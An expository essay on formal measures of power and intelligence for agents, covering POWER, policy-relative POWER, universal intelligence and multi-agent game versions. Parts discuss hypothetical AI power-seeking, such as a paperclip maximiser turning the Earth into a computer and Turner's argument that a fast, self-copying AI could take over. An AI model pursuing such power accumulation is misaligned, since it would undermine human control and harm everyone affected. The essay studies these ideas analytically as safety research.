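Harris and Suo found a similar shift in a maze. They first gave the agent a discount rate of 0.01, so that a reward two steps away counts a hundredth as much as the same reward one step away. POWER was highest at junctions, lower in corridors and lowest at dead ends, and roughly the same in all cells of the same type. The n/(n + 1) rule predicts this pattern. An agent at a dead end can stay or go back, so it has two choices and scores about 2/3. In a corridor it has three choices and scores about 3/4, and at a three-way junction it has four and scores about 4/5.

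They then compared two junctions with the same number of exits. From the first, the agent needs at least ten steps to reach the bottom-right corner of the maze, while from the second it can reach any cell within seven. The short-sighted agent has about the same POWER at both. At γ = 0.99, where a reward ten steps away keeps 90% of its value, the highest scores are in a few cells near the middle of the maze, and a junction near the edge scores lower than one near the centre. An animation shows this change as the discount rate rises from 0.01 to 0.99.

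The pattern also appeared on an irregular grid with 220 cells. Local surroundings dominated the map for the short-sighted agent, whose discount rate Harris gives as 0.1 in one place and 0.01 in another. At γ = 0.99, longer distances dominated. Harris says the effect is robust and has appeared at every scale tried, though he calls the evidence anecdotal.

Harris rescales the colours in each frame of the animation to that frame's own highest and lowest scores, so these maps don't show that a patient agent has much more to gain from the centre. The agent can undo every move in these mazes, as on the three-by-three grid, so the scores of neighbouring cells again differ by at most 0.01 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.01, a dead end and the corridor cell next to it differ by about 0.08. As γ rises, the top of the ranking becomes more concentrated, but the gap between the highest and lowest scores shrinks.

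This also weakens Harris's suggestion that if POWER becomes concentrated in fewer places as agents become more far-sighted, several agents might compete for those places. He adds that experiments with one agent can't settle the matter. An agent that has to take the cell next door loses very little, so serious competition would need something more, such as one agent being able to block another's way.

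### One room or three

POWER depends on how the modeller divides the world into states, which is the least visible of the modeller's choices. Suppose a robot is locked in a cell for good. If the model has a single state for the cell, the robot has one possible future, and its POWER is 1/2 when rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Now suppose the model has three states for the cell (by the window, by the door and in the corner), and the robot can stay in any of them or move to any other in one step. For each goal, the robot can go to the spot with the highest reward and stay there, so its POWER is the average of the largest of three rewards, which is 3/4. This example is an original illustration, not a published result.

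The prisoner now scores higher than a robot with two rooms, which scores 2/3, even though the cell hasn't changed. The orbit vote also changes with the description. When the cell was one state, it lost to the pair of rooms by two votes to one in the orbit of a single-state reward. Now that it is divided into three states, it wins by three votes to two. The condition in proposition 6.6 now holds in the cell's favour, because a relabelling turns every future open in the two rooms into a future open in the cell. For a given list of states, the vote makes a comparison less dependent on the choice of goals, but the result still depends on which list is used.

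The jump from 1/2 to 3/4 comes from the assumption that rewards are independent. With three independent rewards, some goals give the corner a high reward and the window a low one. Most goals people would think of don't distinguish between parts of a cell in this way. Suppose that with probability c a goal gives all three spots the same reward, and otherwise it draws each reward separately. The POWER of the cell is then 3/4 − c/4. At c = 1/3 it equals that of the two rooms, and at c = 1 it is back to 1/2. A modeller who uses a finer description should therefore also reconsider the goal distribution instead of automatically keeping independent draws.

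Another remedy is to use the same level of detail everywhere. If the model also divides each of the two rooms into three spots, and the robot can get from any of the six spots to any other in one step, the pair of rooms scores 6/7 against the cell's 3/4 and the original order returns. Turner and colleagues rely on this kind of regularity when they argue that their results apply to many of the environments used in reinforcement learning. Their example is a robot that moves through three similar rooms, where its position consists of a room number and a place within the room. But "the same level of detail" has no neutral definition in less regular worlds. Dividing a building by floor area, by the number of objects in each room, or by what its owner cares about would give three different lists of states.

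Modellers can avoid splitting states arbitrarily by basing the model on the agent's design. A robot's sensors determine which situations it can tell apart, and its motors determine what it can do, so an engineer can check a claim that Off is really a million different states. But this moves the choice of states to whoever picked the sensors. If a technician fits a sharper camera to the robot in the cell, the model may gain states and the robot's POWER may rise, even though the robot is just as confined as before.

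The most extreme case arises when the state includes the agent's history, as it did when the itinerary was added so that a reward function could represent a wish to see Paris before Rome. Suppose a robot always has two buttons and every state contains a complete record of its presses, so that different sequences of presses always lead to different states. If the record runs for a fixed number of steps and each state's reward is an independent draw from one distribution, all states reachable after the same number of presses have the same POWER. A robot in a hall with two doors then scores no higher than one in a cupboard whose two buttons do nothing, because almost all the goals in this distribution depend on the exact sequence of presses, which the robot in the cupboard controls completely.

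### Newborns and paperclip maximisers

A commenter on Harris's post objected that if power means having options, a person can only lose it over a lifetime. Life is finite and every decision rules something out, so by this definition a baby should have more power than an adult. Harris accepted the reasoning and proposed an experiment in which the agent enters a permanent "death" state after N turns.

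In a small example, an agent has two rooms and n steps left to live. Rewards are independent and uniform, and they don't depend on the agent's age. For each goal, the agent spends its remaining steps in the better room and then stays in the death state, which has an average reward of 1/2 like any other state. Its POWER is 2/3 − γⁿ/6. The agent therefore has more POWER when it is young than when it is old. At γ = 0.9, its POWER is 0.666 with fifty steps left, 0.609 with ten and 0.517 with one.

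However, this agent can use both rooms from the day it is born. A real newborn can't walk and depends on others for years before most of its options open up. If the model includes this, the newborn is at the entrance to a corridor. Leaving death aside, suppose that each step is a year, that the newborn has ten years of dependence and then a free choice among nine ways of life, and that the adult has settled into a life with two. These are the numbers from the corridor with nine rooms, so the adult has more POWER if γ is below about 0.916 a year, and the newborn has more if γ is above it. Harris conceded more than he had to, because the definition allows either answer, depending on what the newborn's state includes and how much the distant future counts. It seems right that a patient person should see more power in a childhood than an impatient one does.

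The same commenter asked why one should average over goals at all. A *paperclip maximiser*, a hypothetical machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, might be useless for any other purpose. But most people would still call it powerful if it were far more intelligent than humans.

Harris replied that such a machine would go through two phases. It would first build up its POWER, perhaps by turning the Earth into one huge computer. Machines designed to maximise thumbtacks, safety pins or pencils would do the same, which is why this would be a high-POWER state. The machine would then use up its POWER by turning everything into paperclips, and its options would shrink as it approached its goal. Harris concluded that it should end with zero POWER. He called the story hypothetical and suggested testing it by plotting the POWER of each state an agent visits on the way to its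 goal, to see whether POWER first rises and then falls.

The five-state robot shows only half of this pattern. Under independent uniform rewards, a robot with the kitchen goal passes through states with scores of 0.734, 0.667 and 0.5, so its POWER falls from the start. POWER rises only if the agent starts in a poor position, such as the far end of a corridor, and it falls a long way only if the agent can't undo its final step. In Harris and Suo's mazes, an agent going from one dead end to another would pass through better-connected cells, but a far-sighted agent's POWER would fall only slightly at the end, because the agent could always walk back out. The final score also wouldn't be zero, and it would be close to zero only under a distribution such as one that rewards a single state out of a great many.

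The reply is convincing about the machine's position, but the commenter's objection was about the machine's design. POWER is calculated from the best policy for each goal, including making pencils, whether or not the machine could ever find that policy. So a machine that can plan only for paperclips gets the same score as one that can plan for anything, if both are in the same state. The paperclip machine would score high just before it started making paperclips and low once it had finished, by which time the Earth would be gone.

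## Intelligence and position as two readings of the same number

What an agent can achieve depends on its position and on how well it can find and carry out plans. As the paperclip machine example showed, POWER doesn't account for differences in skill, so it measures only the agent's position. This is harmless in a building with a few rooms, where any competent robot can find the best route, but it is a problem when the best policy depends on something the agent can't know.

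In Turner and colleagues' lottery example, one of a buyer's policies is to pick the winning ticket, yet it seems wrong to say that she has the power to win. Suppose the organisers seal six numbers from 1 to 49 in an envelope before tickets go on sale, and the buyer's only goal is to be rich, so being rich has a reward of 1 and everything else 0. Since one of her policies would make her rich, her POWER outside the shop is 1. But there are about 14 million possible tickets, so if she picks one at random, her expected reward is about 0.00000007.

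The envelope matters because the numbers in it are already settled. If a machine draws them after the sale instead, the transition function treats the draw as chance, every ticket is equally likely to win, and her POWER is also about 0.00000007. So the formula handles chance correctly but goes wrong with facts that are settled but unknown to the agent, because the best policy acts as if the agent knew them.

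Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised a similar case with Turner about an agent that wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. The optimal policy is to write down the correct digits, so computers add nothing to the agent's POWER, even though it would seem to need a lot of them. Turner agreed that optimality hides part of what people mean by power. He also attributed the example partly to the formalism, which doesn't represent an agent thinking about its own thinking and realising that more computers would make it more able.

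### Scoring the policies an agent can find

In an appendix, Turner and colleagues replace the best policy with the best one the agent knows about. They call the result suboptimal POWER. *Policy-relative POWER* is a more descriptive name, because the score depends on a rule, written pol, that takes a reward function and a discount rate and returns the policy this agent would follow. The definition is

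policy-relative POWER(s, γ) = E[(1 − γ) × V(s′)]

where s′ is the state the agent reaches from s after one step of that policy, and V(s′) is the value of continuing with the same policy from there. E averages over the goals, the agent's own random choices and any chance in the transitions. At γ = 1 the formula takes a limit, as ordinary POWER does. If pol always returns an optimal policy, the two measures agree.

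Turner and colleagues work through an example that starts at a fork. The agent has 10^(10^10) actions, a one followed by ten billion zeros. Half of them lead to the left branch and half to the right. On the left branch, half the actions lead to outcome 1 and half to outcome 2. On the right branch, one action leads to outcome 3, another leads to outcome 4, and the rest lead to outcome 5. All five outcomes are permanent.

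An agent that practises in a simulator by acting at random soon learns how to reach outcomes 1, 2 and 5, but it will almost certainly never find the other two. Even a billion tries a second since the Big Bang would total fewer than 10^27 actions, far too few to make finding them likely.

At γ = 1 only the permanent outcome affects the score. If each state's reward is an independent draw between 0 and 1, the n/(n + 1) rule gives the average reward of the best outcome the agent can choose.

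| Agent | At the fork | On the left branch | On the right branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Can reach outcomes 1, 2 and 5 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Can reach all five outcomes | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

The scores at the fork show the effect of skill with the position held fixed. The other two columns show that skill can reverse a ranking of positions. A perfect planner has more choice on the right branch, where it can reach three outcomes instead of two. The agent that knows how to reach only three outcomes has more choice on the left, because outcome 5 is the only one it knows how to reach on the right. By Proposition 6.6, the right branch ranks at least as high as the left for a perfect planner under most goal distributions, but this ranking need not hold for other agents.

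Knowing the two hidden actions is worth 1/4 to an agent on the right branch, 1/12 to an agent at the fork, and nothing to an agent on the left branch. How much skill adds to a score depends on position, and vice versa, so the score cannot be divided into separate points for each.

The random agent scores 1/2 because it ignores its goal. An agent that heads for outcome 3 whatever goal it draws also scores 1/2, because the average reward there is 1/2. So policy-relative POWER doesn't rate the brilliant paperclip maximiser as powerful either. It takes the machine's design into account, but it gives a machine that can pursue only one goal about the same score as one that acts at random, because both measures average over goals the machine doesn't have.

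Scores can also fall below 1/2, which ordinary POWER cannot do with independent rewards of this kind. An agent so confused that it always picks the worst of the five outcomes scores 1/6.

This version of the measure partly accommodates the example with pi. Suppose a clerk has to type the next digit, and each goal assigns 1 to typing the right digit and 0 to typing a wrong one. A perfect planner has a POWER of 1 with or without a computer on the desk. A clerk who guesses without the computer and uses it correctly when it is there has a policy-relative POWER of 0.1 without it and 1 with it, so the computer now counts as a source of power. But the modeller had to write into pol that the clerk does better with a computer, so the formula includes this advantage without explaining it.

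### A measure of the agent alone

Policy-relative POWER still scores an agent in one particular place, but a measure of intelligence should presumably not change when the agent moves to another room. In *Universal Intelligence*, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) tried to define such a measure for any agent, human or machine. Their informal definition is that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

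An *environment* in Legg and Hutter's sense includes both the world and the goal. After each action it gives the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Nobody tells the agent the rules, so it has to learn from the rewards what counts as success. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up on two coins, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one head. If the coins are heavily biased, a different guess may be better, and an intelligent player would notice this after a while and switch.

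The *universal intelligence* of an agent with policy π is

Υ(π) = the sum, over all computable environments μ, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the policy's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on an agreed *reference machine*. Choosing this machine is rather like choosing a programming language. Each additional bit halves an environment's weight, so earning half the available reward in a 5-bit environment counts 512 times as much as earning all the available reward in a 15-bit environment.

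Legg and Hutter base these weights on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. If a test asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, but they give a polynomial that also fits these numbers and continues with 58. They want a measure that rewards agents, on average, for making the simpler guess.

By this standard Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at world-champion level, has very little intelligence, because it can only play chess, and chess takes a fairly long program to describe. It scores below a basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward and usually repeats the best one. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment it might be in and picks the action with the highest expected reward, has the highest possible score. Legg and Hutter don't estimate a score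 for humans, but they wonder whether it would be much higher than that of some learning algorithms, since human brains are largely specialised for human senses.

No computer can calculate K exactly, so the formula is a definition rather than a usable test. Legg and Hutter suggest approximating the formula's value by generating random programs as environments and testing the agent in each, much as Harris and Suo sampled goals to estimate POWER.

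The formula has no discount rate γ. Legg and Hutter considered including one but rejected it because they wanted a single definition, not a different one for each value of γ. Instead, they allow only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so each environment determines how much early rewards count relative to late ones.

| Measure | Held fixed | Averaged over | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
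| POWER | The world, the starting state and γ | Goals | The best one for each goal |
| Policy-relative POWER | The world, the starting state, γ and the agent's skill | Goals | The one the agent finds for each goal |
| Universal intelligence | The agent | Computable environments, each with its own goal | The agent's own, which has to discover the goal |

Because of these differences, one measure can rise without another. If a caretaker unlocks a door to new rooms for the five-state robot, the robot's POWER goes up. Its universal intelligence stays the same, since the robot itself hasn't changed. Its policy-relative POWER goes up only if the robot can find the door and use the rooms.

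If the caretaker instead tells the robot about a door that was always open, the robot's POWER doesn't change, but its policy-relative POWER rises. Its universal intelligence barely changes, because this building is one environment among infinitely many and takes a long program to describe. A better general learning program would raise the robot's universal intelligence substantially. It would usually also raise policy-relative POWER, though not in a dead end, where there is nothing to choose.

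Greater intelligence can sometimes even lower the utility an agent achieves. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks a player "Yes or No?" about each in turn. The player gets the note by saying yes and loses it by saying no. By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player has worked this out and says yes. The man then shoots the player, who has won at most $120 from the first twelve notes. A less intelligent player who happened to say no to the thirteenth note and yes to all the others would leave alive with $190.

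Legg and Hutter call this "dumb luck". They argue that intelligence means taking the actions that seem most likely to succeed given what the agent knows, even if those actions sometimes fail. The smarter policy does worse at this table for a player who wants both the money and his life.

The perfect planner in the POWER formula also says no to the thirteenth note, as if it had known about the gun, because it already has the right policy for this environment. The theory behind AIXI defines a perfect agent differently, as one that starts out not knowing which environment it is in and has to learn.

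### A prisoner, an heir and a locksmith

Power and intelligence are both defined here as an ability to achieve goals, so one could argue that a power score is just an intelligence score under another name. Their mathematical definitions are also similar. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a policy's universal intelligence is the value it achieves in one mixture of all the environments.

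Suppose all the environments in the mixture have the same building and starting point but differ in their rewards. If they are weighted by the goal distribution, the policy's value in this mixture is very nearly its policy-relative POWER. The main remaining difference is that Legg and Hutter's agent has to discover its goal from the rewards, whereas pol receives the goal as an input. The two measures can also share a scale, since *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that suitably symmetric weights give a policy of acting at random an intelligence of 1/2, the random agent's score at the fork.

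So the two are close relatives in form. They still measure different things, as becomes clear when skill and position point in opposite directions.

Suppose a brilliant prisoner is in a cell that the model treats as a single state with no way out. With independent uniform rewards, his POWER and policy-relative POWER are both 1/2, and no amount of intelligence would change either. A dull heir who owns a nine-room house, and can go straight to any room and stay there, has a POWER of 0.9. If he can find his way to only two of the rooms, his policy-relative POWER is 2/3, which is still more than the prisoner's. If he wanders without regard to his goal, it is 1/2.

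A policy-relative score of 1/2 therefore fits both a genius in a cell and a fool in a mansion. To tell them apart, we have to ask how each would score in the other's place. The genius would score 0.9 in the mansion, while the fool would score 1/2 in the cell, as any agent would.

Suppose a prisoner's cell has a lock that takes a four-digit code. He gets one attempt. The right code leads to the nine rooms, and a wrong one leaves him in the cell for good. With perfect knowledge, he could choose among ten permanent outcomes, since he could also stay in the cell by entering a wrong code on purpose. In the limit γ = 1, his POWER is 10/11, or about 0.909. The ordinary measure assumes this knowledge, so it counts him as practically free, just as it counts the lottery buyer as practically rich. If he has to guess, his policy-relative POWER is 0.50004.

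His brilliance is not much use against a random code. The locksmith who set the code may have ordinary intelligence, but in the same cell he would score 0.909 because he knows it. So even between agents in the same position, a higher policy-relative score can reflect more knowledge rather than more intelligence. The rule pol combines how well an agent reasons with what it happens to know. Universal intelligence mostly filters out such knowledge, because an agent that memorises a few codes gains almost nothing across all computable environments.

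### How intelligence and resources build on each other

Over a longer period, the intelligent prisoner may get out and earn money, and the foolish heir may lose his fortune or hire a clever adviser. The practical reason for treating intelligence and position together is that each can be turned into the other.

In his dissertation, Turner relies on the step from intelligence to position when he replies to people who find it ridiculous that an AI could take over the world. He asks them to consider a machine with general intelligence that reasons up to a million times faster than a brain, reads thousands of books in seconds, has easily extended memory, can rewrite its own program, and runs copies of itself on thousands of computers. He does not find it ridiculous that such a machine could take over, though he says there is no danger of this at present.

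The argument is plausible, but the list already includes both intelligence and position. Fast reasoning and quick reading are part of the machine's intelligence. Access to its own program and to thousands of other computers is part of its position, and the same machine running on one isolated computer would lack that access. Turner assumes the machine already has much of the position that its intelligence is supposed to gain.

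The same is true of one of his historical examples. He replies to people who think the theory of computation limits what an AI could do that in 1940 it seemed possible for Hitler to win, without anyone solving intractable optimisation problems for his supply lines. This shows that a bid for world power doesn't require solving such problems. But Hitler had an army and an industrial economy, and he would have been much less dangerous without them.

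Resources can also count as intelligence, depending on where we draw the boundary between the agent and its environment. Buying a computer improves the clerk's position if the computer is part of the environment, but makes him more intelligent if it is part of him. Legg and Hutter have no objection to the second description, since they reject definitions of intelligence that consider how much computation an agent uses. They argue that nobody would call a rat with human-level abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. By the same reasoning, a slow program on a huge computer can be as intelligent as an efficient one on a laptop. They consider efficiency an important research aim but not part of intelligence.

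For software, separating intelligence from position is a practical problem. If a company rents a thousand more processors for an AI system, it can describe the same change as an increase in the system's capability or in its resources. A modeller who treats the processors both as part of the agent and as part of its favourable position would count them twice.

### Objections to universal intelligence that apply to power scores

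Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that the ranking of two agents can change with the choice of reference machine. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple. In 2015, Hutter and Jan Leike published a much more pessimistic result.

Leike and Hutter note that the weights only have to give every computable environment some positive share, so they can strongly favour an environment built around a single policy. For any computable policy, such as always pressing the left button, one can construct an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but never gives any reward again once the agent does anything else. Leike and Hutter call this punishment going to hell, and they call weights that favour such an environment strongly enough a *dogmatic prior*. An AIXI with this prior keeps pressing the left button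 unless it expects very little reward from doing so.

They then show that AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum intelligence under an unfavourable choice of weights, while any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum under a favourable one. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective". Their weights are contrived, as they in effect admit by referring to unlucky or adversarial choices. But ruling such weights out requires an account of which reference machines are natural, and neither paper provides one.

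Power scores have a milder form of this weakness, because the ranking of two limited agents can depend entirely on the goal distribution. At the fork, if the distribution always rewards outcome 5, the agent that knows outcomes 1, 2 and 5 scores 1, the same as the perfect planner. If it always rewards outcome 3, that agent scores 0. An agent that knew only the two hidden actions would get the opposite scores. No goal distribution can rank another agent in the same position above the perfect planner, because the planner has the best policy for each goal separately. AIXI has no such guarantee, since it has to act before it knows what environment it is in.

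Another complaint is that universal intelligence gives too much weight to simple environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) observes that almost all environments have a complexity of more than 100 bits, yet an agent's universal intelligence depends almost completely on how it does in the rest. An agent could therefore fail in almost all environments and still score highly.

POWER with independent rewards has the opposite bias. In a building with a thousand rooms, a typical reward function drawn this way assigns the rooms a thousand unrelated numbers. Goals that a person could state in a sentence, such as being in a room with a window, have practically no weight. An agent that can pursue any such goal but does badly when the rewards have no pattern would score poorly, although most people would think it quite able.

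One could give simpler goals more weight, as Legg and Hutter do with environments. This would reduce the weight of patternless goals, but it would need a justification. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) treats Legg and Hutter's definition as a conscientious effort but rejects their use of Occam's razor to motivate it. The appeal to Occam's razor is weaker still for goals. An agent that has to learn about its surroundings needs some such principle for deciding which explanations to believe, but its goals are not explanations. A preference for simple goals would have to rest on evidence about how people choose goals or how training produces them, and measuring simplicity would again require a reference machine.

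## Power when the other players' strategies are held fixed

Suppose a second robot is in the five-state building and has a switch that can lock either the kitchen or the workshop. The first robot is in the hall and wants one of those two rooms, with equal probability. On its own, it had a POWER of 1 there because it could go straight to the room it wanted. If the second robot never touches the switch, the first robot's POWER is still 1. If the second robot always locks the kitchen before the first robot moves, the first robot's POWER drops to 1/2. If the second robot knows which room the first robot wants and locks it, the first robot's POWER is 0.

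The starting state is the same each time, including the switch's position, so a state alone doesn't determine what an agent can achieve once somebody else also makes choices. The modeller also has to specify what the other robot will do. Its behaviour then becomes part of the transition function, much like a high threshold that sometimes traps the robot, and the original formula applies again. Stavrianos and Turner (2021), in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, turned this idea into a definition for any number of players. Jacob Stavrianos did the work as a research project with Turner as his mentor.

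### Teammates who help, sabotage or pursue their own ends

Their example is a team project in which each member has a goal for the finished product and the result depends on everyone's work. The question is how well one member, such as the designer, can expect to do.

In the best case, her teammates ask what she wants and carry out her orders. In the worst case, they work against her whatever she wants. In Stavrianos's example, they spend the meeting breaking her knees and her laptop. More often, they have their own goals, which partly overlap with hers.

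Turner first thought that power might be the ability to get one's way in the worst case, when everyone else does their best to prevent it. He later wrote that this "wasn't quite right", but didn't give a reason. A team of two illustrates one problem. Suppose a designer and an engineer each work on either a quick version or a polished version of the product, and the team delivers a version only if both work on it. An engineer who wanted to thwart the designer could always work on the version she doesn't want. The designer's worst-case score is therefore 0 whether the actual engineer is hostile or agrees with her about everything, so the score doesn't describe her situation very well.

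The worst case is still useful for other purposes. In *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, Li and Dennis argue for limiting the concentration of power in teams of learning agents, because otherwise a single agent that fails or is hostile could ruin the reward of all the others.

### POWER in a Bayesian game

Stavrianos and Turner use a *Bayesian game*, a standard model of players who may not know each other's goals. Each player receives a *type*, which determines that player's reward function. The types come from a joint probability distribution that every player knows. The players choose their actions without seeing what the others choose, and each receives a payoff that depends on all the actions and on the player's own type. A *strategy* is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every type the player might have.

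With the other players' strategies fixed, the POWER of player i is

POWER(i, σ) = E[the maximum, over i's actions a, of f(t, a)]

where σ is the list of all the players' strategies, t is player i's type, and f(t, a) is the payoff that a player of type t can expect from action a, given the others' strategies. E averages over the types that player i might have. The expected payoff f takes into account what t reveals about the other players' types, and any randomness in their choices. The game is over after one round, so the formula needs no discount rate and has no present reward to subtract.

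In the two-person team, suppose each member has a favourite version, equally likely to be either of the two, and gets a payoff of 1 if the team delivers it and 0 otherwise. If the engineer works on his own favourite, the designer's POWER is the probability that their favourites match. This is 1/2 if their favourites are independent, 0.8 if they agree four times out of five, 1 if they always agree, as with a helpful teammate, and 0 if they always disagree, as with a saboteur. The engineer follows the same strategy in every case, and only the relation between the two goals changes.

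Her POWER doesn't depend on her own strategy. Even if she does no work on the project, her POWER is what she could have achieved by working on the right version.

For the designer, working on her favourite is a *best response* to the engineer's strategy, meaning that no other strategy would earn her more against it. His strategy is also a best response to hers, so the two form a *Nash equilibrium*, in which every player's strategy is a best response to the others'.

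### What the scores add up to

In a *constant-sum game*, the players' payoffs always add up to the same total c. If c is zero, one player's gain is the others' loss. Stavrianos and Turner prove that in such a game the players' POWERs add up to at least c, and to exactly c only in a Nash equilibrium.

The proof starts with one player of one type. The player's strategy earns an average of the payoffs from the actions it might pick, and an average can't be higher than the best of them. This holds for every type, so averaging over types shows that each player's POWER is at least the payoff the player expects from their strategy.

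Adding these inequalities over the players shows that the total of the POWERs is at least the total of the expected payoffs. That second total is c, because the actual payoffs add up to c in every round.

The two totals are equal only if no player's POWER exceeds that player's expected payoff. In that case, every player already picks a best action for every type that can occur, so their strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

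The theorem covers fewer situations than the general definition suggests, because the payoffs must add up to c for every combination of types. Suppose any type of one player can meet any type of the other. If we change only one player's type and keep the actions fixed, the other player's payoff stays the same, so the first player's must too. The players' goals therefore don't vary with their types.

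The players' goals can vary if their types come in matched pairs, so that whenever one player wants the window open, the other wants it shut. But in a two-player game, each player can then deduce the other's goal from their own. So the theorem doesn't cover two opponents who are unsure of each other's goals, although Bayesian games are designed to model this kind of uncertainty.

### Matching pennies

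In *matching pennies*, two players each show one side of a coin. The matcher wins if the sides are the same, and the mismatcher wins if they differ. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1, so c is zero.

If both players always show heads, the matcher wins every round. The matcher's POWER is 1, because heads is the best reply to heads. The mismatcher's POWER is also 1, because they could win every round by switching to tails, so the sum is 2. If both players choose heads or tails at random with equal probability, neither can do better than break even, so each has a POWER of 0 and the sum is 0.

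In general, if a player shows heads with probability p, the opponent's POWER is the distance of 2p − 1 from zero.

| Matcher shows heads | Mismatcher shows heads | Matcher's POWER | Mismatcher's POWER | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Always | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 75% | 75% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 50% | 75% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sum can exceed c because the same prize can count towards both players' POWER when one of them makes a mistake. When both always show heads, there is one prize per round. It counts towards the matcher's POWER because the matcher wins it, and towards the mismatcher's because the mismatcher could have won it. Only one of them can win the prize, but each player's POWER is calculated with the other's strategy held fixed. Stavrianos gives the example of a chess game between two beginners, which either side could easily win by playing perfectly.

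Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, found it odd that the players' total power rises as they all play worse, since nobody in a zero-sum game benefits when everyone plays badly. He suggested defining "useful power" as a player's share of the total. Turner replied that this would make a quantity look constant when it isn't, and that the naive intuition behind it was probably wrong. A share also wouldn't help much here, because when both players always show heads, each has half of the total even though the matcher wins every round.

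### Does better play make power scarce?

Stavrianos and Turner draw from the theorem a general principle of *power scarcity*, that players tend to gain POWER at one another's expense. For example, if a match on heads pays the matcher 3 instead of 1, and costs the mismatcher 3, the matcher's equilibrium POWER rises from 0 to 1/3 and the mismatcher's falls from 0 to −1/3. The principle can fail away from equilibrium. In the original game, if both players stop randomising and always show heads, each player's POWER rises from 0 to 1.

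They also suggest that POWER becomes scarcer as agents get smarter and take the opportunities open to them. This would fit Turner's earlier conjecture that agents don't fight over resources until they are sufficiently advanced. But the theorem only identifies where total POWER is lowest, and doesn't show that smarter agents end up there.

In the third row of the table, total POWER is 0.5 and the mismatcher favours heads. If the matcher notices this and switches to showing heads every time, its expected payoff rises from 0 to 0.5, but total POWER rises to 1.5, because a player who always shows heads is easy to beat. If the mismatcher then switches to tails, the matcher follows, and the two chase each other forever. The total stays at 2, its highest possible value, even though each player takes every opportunity to exploit the other. "Smarter" therefore has to mean harder to exploit as well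 as better at exploiting others.

Learning algorithms can have the same problem. In *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Abe, Ariu and colleagues (2022) discuss a well-known method that gradually shifts probability towards actions with higher expected payoffs. The players' strategies approach an equilibrium when averaged over time, but their current strategies can cycle or drift away. Abe and colleagues add a small "mutation" that keeps pulling each player towards a reference strategy, and they prove that the current strategies then settle near an equilibrium. Adjusting the reference strategy along the way can bring the players to an exact equilibrium.

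### An old quantity under a new name

For two-player zero-sum games, Abe and colleagues describe *exploitability*, an existing measure of how far players are from equilibrium. It is the sum of what each player could earn with a best response to the other's strategy. It is never negative, and it is zero only in a Nash equilibrium. With fixed payoffs, exploitability equals the two players' total POWER, so the theorem was already known in that case.

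*OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a software framework for reinforcement learning in games, defines a version for any number of players called *NashConv*, the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response. In a constant-sum game with fixed payoffs, total POWER is the constant sum c plus NashConv. In matching pennies, NashConv is 2 when both players always show heads, because the matcher has nothing to gain and the mismatcher could raise its payoff from −1 to 1.

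The alignment researcher Adam Shimi made a related complaint under the original post. He did not dispute the mathematics, but he thought the post cleanly formalized something obvious, that the better one player plays in a constant-sum game, the less able the others are to get what they want.

Turner replied that the result hadn't been obvious to him. He had expected the players' POWERs to add up to the same total whatever strategies they used, and at first he didn't believe Stavrianos's theorem. He was excited that one could now use a definition mirroring the single-agent one to prove the old intuition that, if people's goals conflict, one person's gain in power must eventually be another's loss.

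As Shimi understood it, Turner had first expected POWER to work like a player's chance of winning, but it measures how well the player could do if everyone else's strategies stayed fixed. Shimi admitted that he had missed this point on his first reading, and said it made him a bit more excited about the definition. He also pointed out that the new definition hides a hard problem, because the modeller has to find out what the other players' strategies are, which isn't necessary when measuring the worst case.

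Shimi was largely right about the theorem, and the overlap with exploitability supports his view. The definition is more useful than the theorem because it also applies to games that aren't constant-sum, such as the designer's project. But in those games, assuming that everyone plays an equilibrium may still not determine the score.

### When giving up options wins

In the game of *Chicken*, two drivers head towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. If neither does, they crash. *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2005) describes a version in which two countries dispute a piece of territory and each decides whether to mobilise its army. Suppose each country gets 0 if both mobilise, which probably means war, and 2 if neither does. If only one mobilises, it takes the territory and gets 3, while the other gets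 1.

This game has three equilibria. In two of them, one country mobilises and has a POWER of 3, while the other holds back and has a POWER of 1. In the third, each mobilises with probability 1/2, and both have a POWER of 1.5. So the same country can have a POWER of 3, 1.5 or 1 in equilibrium, and the definition doesn't determine which.

A country can try to settle the matter by making it impossible for itself to back down. If the other side sees this, its best response is to hold back, and the committed country gets 3. Turner mentioned in his reply to Shimi that a driver can likewise force the other to swerve by convincing him that he will tear off his own steering wheel.

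POWER with fixed strategies can't capture this advantage. If the other players don't react, giving up an option can never raise a player's POWER, because the best remaining option can't be better than the best of the original ones. For example, if the other country keeps mobilising half the time, a country that can no longer back down still has a POWER of 1.5.

The economist Thomas Schelling (1956) analysed this kind of tactic in *An Essay on Bargaining*. He imagines a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000. The buyer makes a binding public bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Paying $19,000 would now leave him $4,000 worse off than walking away. The seller can see this, and if the house is worth less than $16,000 to her, she does better to accept that price than to lose the sale.

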